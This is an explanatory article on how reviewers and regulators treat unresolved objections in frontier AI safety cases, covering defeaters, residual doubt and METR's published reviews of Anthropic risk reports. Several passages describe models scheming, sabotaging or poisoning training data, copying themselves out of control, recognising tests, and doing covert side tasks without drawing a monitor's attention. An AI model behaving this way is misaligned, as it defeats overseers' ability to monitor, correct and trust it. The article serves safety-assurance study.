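# How regulators should handle unresolved concerns in reviews of AI safety cases

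## What is a safety case, and who reviews it before an AI model is released?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways for decades. Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have begun to adopt the method. Before a release, the developer sets out why it believes the model will not cause serious harm, and someone who did not write the argument looks for faults in it. The developer may fix or explain some of these faults in time, but a regulator then has to decide how any unresolved ones should affect the release.

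### The parts of a safety case

Much of the AI field takes its definition of a safety case from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The paper also includes a sketch of an example safety case, which shows how the parts fit together.

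Suppose a developer wants to let anyone with a free online account use a new model. The developer's top-level claim, the overall conclusion it wants to establish, is that the model poses no unacceptable risk in that setting. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer then breaks this claim into sub-claims. Here, it claims that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a series of "red lines", each marking a dangerous capability. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside experts who attacked the system, and a record of how other experts chose the red lines. In its arguments, the developer explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together establish the top-level claim.

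A safety case also has a stated scope and a set of assumptions, which are easy to overlook. The scope is the model, safeguards and type of access that the case covers. The assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the argument to work. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. If the model improves by more than that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

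A reviewer therefore has to check at least whether the conclusion follows from the sub-claims and whether the evidence supports those sub-claims. The first check looks harder in this example. No capability test measures a one-in-ten-million yearly risk of mass death, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the step from "below the red lines" to "below the risk threshold". Competent people can accept every test result and still disagree about that step. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be sound or sufficient for a real model.

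They insist that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument otherwise. If decision-makers apply this presumption, an unanswered objection to an essential step in the argument counts against release, even when the reviewer has not shown that the model is dangerous.

### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases began in Britain, though accounts differ on when. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a talk from the safety consultancy Adelard, begins instead with the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. After Lord Cullen's report on the accident, offshore operators had to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major accident hazards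 and reduced the risks to people to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The two dates are compatible if nuclear engineers used the method first and the 1992 offshore rules made it prominent. Regulators had previously written detailed rules for operators to follow, but safety cases required operators to explain why their own installations were safe.

Clymer and colleagues, and later Buhl and colleagues, brought the idea to frontier AI in papers published in 2024. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and that November its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed them among the processes the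 company had introduced.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK institute wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case. Reviewers should therefore expect to raise some objections that no developer can currently answer.

### How a review runs

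Buhl, Hilton and colleagues draw the simplest version of the review as a loop. The writer sends the case to a team of challengers, who either return it with comments or pass it on to a decision-maker, who can also return it with comments or let it proceed. In more detail, the process has six stages: submission, questions, draft findings, the developer's reply, final findings and the decision to release.

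One published review shows most of these stages and what happens when one is incomplete or missing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

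At submission, a reviewer should receive the safety case, its supporting evidence and a statement of the decision the case is meant to inform. Barrett and colleagues had only public documents, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The period for questions was short. DeepMind clarified the intent of its top-level claim before the project began, and after that the reviewers mostly filled the gaps themselves. For instance, they had to supply their own definition of "severe harm" because the case contained none.

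The six team members first read the case separately, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. Together they then checked the argument's logic, identified ways the model could do damage, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify release. DeepMind could comment on the draft findings near the end, and the team published its final findings. The review was an experiment in method, so no release decision followed. In a review before release, the findings would go to whoever makes the decision, such as a company's board or a regulator.

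One round of this work took about four person-months, with each team member working roughly one day a week for three months. That is about 13 working days per person, so the same team working full time might finish a round in under three weeks. The US government has been asking developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. A full review of a safety case might just fit into those 30 days, but it would leave very little time for the developer to reply and for the reviewers to consider the reply. Tight schedules will leave concerns open that another month of discussion would have settled.

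### Four kinds of reviewer

The choice of reviewer matters as much as the review procedure, because reviewers differ in what information they can see, what they can publish and whether they can stop a release.

An internal challenge team works for the developer but did not write the case. It can see more than any other reviewer, potentially including the model itself and unpublished test results. It can publish only what the company agrees to, and can halt a release only as far as company rules and leaders allow. OpenAI, for example, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee, but this wording does not commit it to that further review. At Google DeepMind, according to *All the lab's AI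 safety plans* (2025), a survey of company policies, internal councils review and approve the response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold.

A contracted third party sees what the developer chooses to share and publishes what its contract allows. It can advise against a release, but the developer can still go ahead. In September 2026, six large technology companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators work without uniform rules, have a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, relied on a public document, so they could publish what they liked but saw far less than an internal team would have.

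Government institutes are harder to classify. Hatheway (2026) pointed out in May, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that the US one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers. The wider federal review then under discussion would not necessarily have blocked any release. On paper, then, such an institute sees only what developers agree to show it and does not block releases. But a month later, a former White House staffer argued in the essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the government's voluntary testing programme had in effect become a licensing system. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. This is one commentator's reading. The essay complains that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get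 approval, and Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to publish the details of its assessment framework. A developer may therefore not learn which concern is holding up its model.

A regulator has legal powers over the developer, which depend on the law that created the regulator. Buhl and colleagues note that in the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses the operator to build or run the facility. They suggest that a body reviewing AI safety cases would ideally have access to the model and the power to demand information. It would also need secure storage, because the cases will contain trade secrets. Those secrets limit what a regulator can publish, but it can still explain its decisions and issue guidance on how it reviews cases.

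### What counts as an unresolved concern

An unresolved concern is an objection that a reviewer has raised and does not regard as answered when the review ends. The reviewer's view is the one that counts here. A developer may have replied at length and consider the matter closed, and the concern is still unresolved if the reviewer read the reply and was not persuaded. (Safety engineers have a more exact vocabulary for this, in which a specific reason for doubt is a "defeater" and one that somebody has assessed, disclosed and accepted is a "residual doubt".)

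Reviews also contain items that resemble concerns, and the DeepMind review has examples of most kinds. One is a request for information, which a one-line answer might resolve. DeepMind had said its case applied to "internal deployment", and the reviewers asked whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

By contrast, Barrett and colleagues objected to one of DeepMind's main premises, that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone having to hide anything. Further stealth test results would not answer this concern, because it is about whether stealth is needed at all. DeepMind would have to defend the premise, drop it or narrow its top-level claim.

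A recommendation proposes an action for the developer, such as making the tests more like real use. Accepting it doesn't necessarily resolve the concern behind it, because the developer can promise better tests for the next model and still release this one based on the old evidence. The developer can also decline the recommendation and address the concern another way.

Only a reviewer with the power to approve a release can refuse it. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early, on grounds they found almost immediately, and asked for the missing material before continuing. In a review before release, such a rejection would delay the release only if the developer had agreed to wait for the reviewer or the law required it to. A regulator can also record a serious concern and still approve the release.

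Stroud's talk includes an everyday example of that last possibility, the certificate from a British roadworthiness test on a BMW. The car passed in April 2026, but the tester recorded two defects as "advisories", a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp unit. The certificate has a section for such findings, headed "Monitor and repair if necessary", where the owner can see them.

A request for information can also become a concern. This happens if the review ends without an answer from the developer and the missing fact matters to the top-level claim, because nobody has then shown the claim to be true.

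### The complaint from safety engineering

Some safety case experts think the AI version has lost important parts of the original. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at York, make this criticism most directly. They mainly object that AI researchers have mostly treated the safety case as a justification written once the model exists. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. Writing it afterwards amounts to saying that the model is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing bad. Aircraft engines, they note, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing before release is only one step.

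Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some safety cases are constructed. In one published template for an AI safety case, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. They also object to having a third party give the regulator a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, a proposal that Buhl and colleagues mention favourably. They say that safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a reason to doubt counter-cases, which are closely related, although Barrett and colleagues found theirs useful for turning scattered doubts into an argument.

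They want the safety case to rest on ordinary risk management instead. The developer would first identify the hazards, remove those it can and reduce the rest. It would keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what the developer is doing about it. An identified "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The argument would cover development, deployment and the period after release.

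The criticism about timing is fair for much of the published work but less so for Buhl and colleagues, who call the safety case a living document and tell developers to start it when they plan a training run. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that passage but find it brief. They also concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for systems as unpredictable as AI. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though practitioners mostly believe they do. Still, Barrett and colleagues went through a real AI safety case line by line and found many of the same things missing, including a documented hazard analysis and any account of why the remaining risks were acceptable. Some of their team also came from safety engineering, so the agreement is not wholly independent.

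OpenAI now says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. These guidelines do not cover internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. Timing matters because a reviewer who first sees the safety case when the model is finished may object to a choice made early in training. By then, the developer can do little except retrain the model, restrict its use or release it with the objection unresolved.

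## When does an objection to a safety case count as resolved?

To resolve an objection, the developer has to produce better evidence, repair the argument, alter the system, or show that the objection was mistaken. Safety engineers have a procedure for this that works well when somebody can investigate and remove the objection, but much less well for the objections nobody can remove, which a regulator is likely to face at the end of a review.

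### Three kinds of defeater

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives useful examples of defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt. The examples concern part of a hypothetical safety case about new types of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to react quickly. It claims to need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline: one to detect it, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down.

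A *rebutting* defeater contradicts a claim. For example, if a developer claims that it will detect every new type of attack within a day, a reviewer can argue that it won't, because some have gone unnoticed for many weeks.

An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, a developer might cite a successful test of its emergency protocol to show that it can shut the model down within a day. A reviewer may accept the test result but doubt that it supports the claim, because in a real emergency executives would be under pressure to keep the product online and may not follow the protocol.

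An *undermining* defeater discredits the evidence itself. Elsewhere in the same safety case, the developer relies on tests of the model's hacking skills. If the evaluators were under pressure and chose tasks likely to give the result they wanted, the scores are weak evidence of those skills.

The three labels come from eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, 2024). Sources apply the labels differently. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby count insufficient evidence as a form of undercutting. Barrett and colleagues treat the objection about unnoticed attacks as a challenge to the developer's evidence, though the same history also contradicts the claim.

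Whether the reply fits the objection matters more than the exact label. Ten more successful shutdown tests wouldn't answer the worry about executives. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision, which might answer it. For slow detection, they suggest reducing the model's ability to create new attacks and then collecting fresh evidence. Biased tests require new tests, preferably with tasks that somebody else has chosen.

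### From objection to residual doubt

Barrett's teams handle defeaters with Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in their paper of that name. Its demanding standard, which they call indefeasibility, requires that the developer has dealt with every doubt anyone has identified and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby expect every case to contain some residual doubts, but they allow these only if the developer has examined each one and made a conscious decision about it.

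The developer starts by writing down the objection, or defeater, much as engineers record hazards in a hazard log. Current practice is inconsistent. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws 16 criteria for a good record from a review of 46 papers. The record should include the expertise of whoever raised the objection, the reasoning behind it, its severity and any risk that remains after the developer's response. If the developer dismissed the objection, the record should explain why. Gohar and colleagues also want to preserve the exchange between the two sides, because an auditor can learn as much from a rejected argument as from an accepted one. They have tried their format on two case studies but have not yet studied how practitioners use it.

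Next, somebody has to find out whether the defeater is right. When the doubt concerns evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown test succeeds with probability 0.95 if the company would shut the model down in an emergency, and with probability 0.90 if executives would refuse, because they have no reason to refuse in a test. The measure is then about 0.03, so the test provides almost no evidence on this point. A test with real money at stake might succeed with probability only 0.20 if executives would refuse in an emergency, which would raise the measure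 to about 0.65. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers here and think that rough judgements of low, medium and high are usually enough.

The investigation can refute the defeater, which is then dropped, or sustain it, in which case the developer has to change the system or the argument. If the investigation is inconclusive, then under Assurance 2.0, as Barrett and colleagues explain, the challenged claim remains unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. The reviewer only has to raise a specific doubt that the developer can't resolve, not prove the objection. This rule fits the presumption that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. But it would also let a reviewer stall a release with idle objections, which is partly why Gohar and colleagues want every defeater to come with a clear rationale.

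A defeater that the developer can't fully remove may become a residual doubt. The developer has to assess its risk explicitly, and someone has to accept that risk. Such doubts can concern the logic of the argument, the quality of the evidence, or a step that is valid in theory but wrong for the setting. Barrett and colleagues would also include doubts about outside conditions the developer doesn't control.

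Barrett and colleagues define residual doubts as minor. If a doubt is significant and the developer can neither remove nor reduce it, the case has failed to establish its top-level claim. The developer therefore can't save the case by calling a serious objection residual. In their own example, Barrett and colleagues can treat the doubt about detecting new attacks as residual only by assuming that monitoring does find them, though sometimes late. They admit that the doubt would probably be larger in practice. The method leaves practitioners to decide what counts as minor, so a developer and a reviewer can easily disagree.

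A residual doubt can also be an unresolved concern if the developer has accepted a risk that the reviewer still thinks is too large. Accepting the doubt completes the developer's safety case, but a regulator should be able to see that the two sides still disagree.

### Putting numbers on confidence

A regulator might want to know how much an open objection matters. The crudest approach is to count objections. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure, the "Baconian probability", that reports the number of resolved objections, or "defeaters", alongside the total. A case with 17 of its 18 defeaters resolved scores 17|18, whether the remaining defeater is a typing error or a fatal flaw.

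Barrett and colleagues express confidence in claims as probabilities. If a claim requires all of its sub-claims to be true, and the sub-claims are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidences in the sub-claims. In an invented example, a top-level claim depends on three independent sub-claims, held at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. Confidence in the top-level claim is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.81. If a reviewer's objection cuts one sub-claim from 0.95 to 0.70, confidence in the top-level claim falls to about 0.60.

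Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious calculation, the "sum of doubts", which adds up the doubt in each sub-claim and subtracts the total from 1. In the illustration, the doubts before the objection are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, which gives a result of 0.80. The objection raises the first doubt to 0.30, which lowers the result to 0.55.

Multiplying is wrong if the sub-claims aren't independent. In the cyberattack example, the same budget and the same people may support detection, the update to the safety case and the shutdown, so one shortage could make all three fail. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence without it, because the chance that at least one sub-claim is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. Confidence in the whole claim also can't exceed confidence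 in its least certain sub-claim.

| Illustration | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Objection cuts one sub-claim from 0.95 to 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Same objection cuts two sub-claims from 0.95 to 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The last row is the most worrying because an objection to one sub-claim may also weaken another that relies on the same test or team. A reviewer who considers only the sub-claim under challenge will miss this. Once two sub-claims are in doubt, the estimate ranges from 0.30 to 0.70, which is too wide to settle much.

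Dependence does even more damage when a developer relies on backups. Suppose two checking tools each miss 10% of dangerous code. If their misses are independent, only 1% gets past both. If they miss the same code, the full 10% gets past both and the second tool adds no protection.

Barrett and colleagues count seven components beneath the seven-day claim, including the side assumptions. Even if these are independent, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the claim, which is only a small part of a full safety case. Multiplying lower illustrative confidences, between 0.6 and 0.9, gives about 0.17, and the sum of doubts gives zero. A more thorough case can also score worse than a careless one, because each extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the overall confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by adjusting the figures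 by hand, which brings back the subjectivity that the numbers were meant to reduce.

Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain these inputs with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, in roles such as economist or futurist. The panel estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters from a published template for a cyber safety case was right. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them and 19% for the eighth, which concerned models that scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model probably share many of its mistakes. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, but most defeaters have no known outcome to check estimates against.

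According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby think the absolute values mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons. In 19 interviews that the same paper cites, 13 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. A regulator could still use the arithmetic to see which objections affect the top-level claim most, but it would be a mistake to set a pass mark of, say, 0.95 and let developers meet it by calculation.

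### Which objection to investigate first

A safety team can rarely investigate every defeater at once, so Barrett and colleagues propose an order. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first. Next are those that would force wide changes to the system or the argument, since such changes could make earlier work useless. The team then ranks the rest with a score:

(weighted probability + weighted impact) / weighted effort

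The probability is the chance that the defeater is right, and the impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the team refuted it. The effort is the work needed to find out whether the defeater is right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two objections from the cyberattack example illustrate the scoring, using hypothetical values and equal weights. The slow-detection objection has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, for a score of 1.38. The executive-pressure objection has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, for a score of 0.85. The team should therefore investigate slow detection first.

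Impact hardly affects the ranking in this example. If it were zero for both defeaters, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and the order would be the same. Barrett and colleagues notice the mismatch in scale and advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. They also warn that the method assumes defeaters are independent, although one investigation may settle two of them, or a change made to address one may remove another.

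A developer can sensibly use such a score to plan its work, but it is a poor guide to release because dividing by effort ranks easier objections higher. Among the objections that reach the scoring stage, a developer short of time will tend to resolve the easy ones and still have the hard ones open at the release date. A regulator should care about how much harm an open objection could allow, however hard it is to investigate.

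### The missing risk assessment

The developer must assess the risk of a residual doubt before anyone accepts it, but Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for doing so. Bloomfield and Rushby say this assessment may be possible for some doubts but not others.

The cyberattack example shows why this is hard. Suppose the developer's monitoring may take more than a day to detect a new type of attack. To assess that risk, experts would have to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do before anyone noticed. But the developer adopted monitoring because nobody could predict these attacks, so the experts' estimates would face the same uncertainty that monitoring was supposed to address.

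Barrett and colleagues suspect this problem will recur across frontier AI, for other kinds of harm and argument. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning the developer would argue that people and systems could withstand a failure it hadn't foreseen. That may be sensible, but resilience is also difficult to show, and they don't work out what evidence would support it.

A related problem is whether the person accepting the risk understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that executives under time pressure will approve documents they don't understand, especially if AI helped to write them. They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, which lists each part of the case they don't fully understand and records whether the decision depends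 on it. If it does, the decision-maker must learn more, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or decline to decide.

The team also designed ways to check these statements. An expert might plant an error in the safety case and see whether the decision-maker finds it, or change one assumption and ask what would follow. The team hasn't yet run these tests, and it leaves open how a chief executive could justify relying on a technology chief, who relies on a research head, who relies on the safety engineers. Still, Assurance 2.0 calls for a conscious decision about each residual doubt, and such a statement would give a regulator some evidence that the decision-maker had made one, though it wouldn't show that the risk was small.

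### Can a safety case stand with open defeaters?

Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In April, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* said that nobody can accept a safety case's residual risks while it has unmitigated defeaters. DeepMind had listed defeaters to its own argument and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind considered these defeaters acceptable residual risks, and objected that it had neither quantified the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

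In August, Barrett and Bloomfield, who had both worked on that review, published the paper on understanding, which contains a safety case with many open defeaters. In the case, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The case's top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. A single death would count as unacceptable.

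Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters against this case, each with a status and a severity. They have replaced the claim that one defeater attacked, and the other 17 remain open in some form. They rate five of those as high in severity and a sixth as high for one branch of the argument. These four entries show the range:

| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight designed for humans may not work equally well on AI | Superseded | Low, because stricter controls replace the assumption |
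| The AI may act faster than oversight can respond | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
| The case doesn't define "basic situational awareness" precisely | Open | Moderate, and a better definition could close it |
| Employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they use the agent | Open | High, and more evidence or argument can't solve it |

They say an unresolved defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or a better argument, and they caution against treating it as evidence that the case will fail.

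The conflict mostly disappears because the two decisions are different. The April reviewers applied the standard for a decision to deploy. The RobotCorp team also began with a deployment decision but couldn't make the case for it. They narrowed the planned use, added controls and changed the decision to whether the company should fund more safety work, leaving any decision to deploy for later. For that purpose, the case only has to show that a sound argument for deployment is achievable. Barrett and colleagues say the case is too immature for an analysis of residual doubt, so they aren't accepting any residual risks and don't break the April rule. They apply that rule themselves elsewhere in the paper, calling DeepMind's case unsound partly because of its unresolved defeaters.

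In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby accepted that a safety case will be incomplete early in development, and they suggested marking each gap with a "something missing here" claim that has no evidence behind it. Work can then continue, and everyone can see that this part of the case is unfinished.

The explanation by stage works only if everyone knows what a safety case is for. The purpose of DeepMind's case was unclear, and the April reviewers chose the stricter reading. If the case was only research, the August approach fits it better, and DeepMind's open defeaters were a list of further work to do. A case written for an early stage can also end up being used at a later one. RobotCorp's list would be acceptable in a request for funding, but the same list would be alarming in a request to deploy.

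A defeater's severity also depends on the rest of the argument. Many of RobotCorp's defeaters come from the DeepMind case, which argued that the model lacked the ability to scheme. Barrett and colleagues say that many would defeat that kind of argument on its own, but matter less to RobotCorp because it also plans physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. For instance, a model that recognises when it is being tested could make the evidence about its abilities unreliable, but the code checks would still apply because they don't depend on the model's test scores. This reasoning is sound, but RobotCorp hasn't gathered the evidence for its new controls, so for now the lower severity depends on safeguards that may not work.

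A similar caution applies when a developer removes a defeater by changing the argument. RobotCorp's original case assumed that human oversight would catch a misbehaving AI as well as it catches a misbehaving employee. Barrett and colleagues replaced that assumption with automated checks on every change and on the agent's whole history of changes. They then cancelled four defeaters that had challenged the idea that a human reviewer could outsmart the agent, including the objection that the agent writes more code than anyone can read. This is a legitimate way to resolve an objection, but the new argument depends on the automated tools having different blind spots, and the team lists the possibility that they may not as a new defeater. When an objection is marked "cancelled", a reviewer should check whether the change resolved the doubt or moved it to another part of the argument.

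The two papers leave one kind of objection unresolved. RobotCorp's employees may come to rely on the agent in ways that nobody can foresee, and the team says that neither more evidence nor better arguments will solve this, so the doubt will remain when the company asks to deploy. A strict reading of the April rule would then block deployment permanently. But the April reviewers also gave a milder version, in which a defeater may remain if someone has assessed, communicated and accepted its risk. RobotCorp could deploy under that version, provided it could assess how unforeseeable changes in behaviour might lead to harm, but neither paper explains how to do that.

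## What have outside reviewers of frontier AI safety cases recorded so far?

Few outside groups have examined a frontier developer's safety argument and published their objections. The fullest records cover four reviews. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the fourth. In all four, some objections were still open at the end, and the model was already in use.

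A risk report works much like a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they chose the name "risk report" because they were only describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that Anthropic had reached a level of risk set in advance. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that this first report took six months, filled 60 pages and drew on information from hundreds of people.

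METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Both deal with "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, it might poison the training data of future models or copy itself out of the company's control. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) deals with a different risk, that Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, including AI research.

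Each time, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low and METR agreed. Nearly everything they disagreed about concerned the argument for that conclusion.

### How METR grades a concern

METR identifies the claims that the developer's conclusion depends on, 15 in March and five in May, and gives each one three scores. The score for analytical rigour reflects whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about how strong the evidence is. The score for adequacy of information reflects whether the developer presents the evidence clearly and without gaps that it could easily fill. The score for agreement reflects whether METR believes the claim itself, based on evidence from the risk report "or from other sources".

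METR then lists its individual objections, often beside the passage it objects to. Each has a topic (rigour or information) and one of three severity grades.

| Severity grade | What METR means by it |
|---|---|
| Minor | The disagreement is very unlikely to change the key conclusion |
| Significant | The disagreement adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim or sub-claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion |
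| Critical | The disagreement is severe enough that it is likely to affect the key conclusion |

METR graded no objection "critical" in any of the three reviews, but this doesn't show that every step in the arguments holds, because the grades depend on whether METR still believes the conclusion. A step can fail completely and the objection will be graded "significant" rather than "critical" if METR has other reasons to think the model safe. Under the theory of defeaters, by contrast, an unanswered objection would leave every claim above it in the argument unsupported.

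In the March review, METR labels some objections "Issue resolved by private correspondence". It uses this label when it dropped an objection after Anthropic supplied information that isn't in the risk report. The objection stays on the list, so readers know that METR raised it and that a private answer satisfied METR, but they usually can't judge the answer.

In March and again in May, METR published two versions of its review. One covers the report as METR received it, and the other covers a revision, which in May was still only expected. METR recommends that readers use the first. By comparing the two, readers can see which objections the developer dealt with by rewriting the report.

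METR also reviews Anthropic's redactions to the public text. It assesses what kind of material was removed and how much, whether the stated reasons are correct, whether the removal fairly balances the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage is important to METR's own disagreements. In March it examined five redactions and accepted all of them, but corrected some of the labels. For example, Anthropic had labeled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive.

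These criteria cover only passages that Anthropic marks as redacted. In May, METR had no marked redactions to comment on, but the section relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

### What Anthropic's private answers settled

For the first review, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to METR and to its own Stress-Testing Team, which wrote a parallel internal review. METR also received a draft of that review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy.

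METR then asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, a list METR calls an assurance checklist. Two of them were that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities, and hadn't penalised it for writing about deception in its reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR can't publish the answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic invited volunteers. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published, which is a limited check on ten assumptions.

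METR followed up on five topics:

- how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitoring
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- the growth in computing power between models
- the training pressure on reasoning traces
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it

Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the reasoning traces was negligible. After METR asked about this, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Monitors read these traces for signs of bad intent, and a model under such pressure may learn to leave the signs out. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's admission that "internal miscommunications" on this subject became clear only through METR's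 questions.

METR had to take other answers largely on trust. For instance, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power, even though those estimates affected how far METR could rely on experience with older models.

In the March review, METR asked about more than two dozen points. One concerned Anthropic's scan of Opus 4.6's simulated training tasks for incentives to seek power. METR at first graded the lack of detail about the scan as a significant issue, but lowered the grade to minor because Anthropic privately supplied more results and described a human review. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.

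Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, it then said that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

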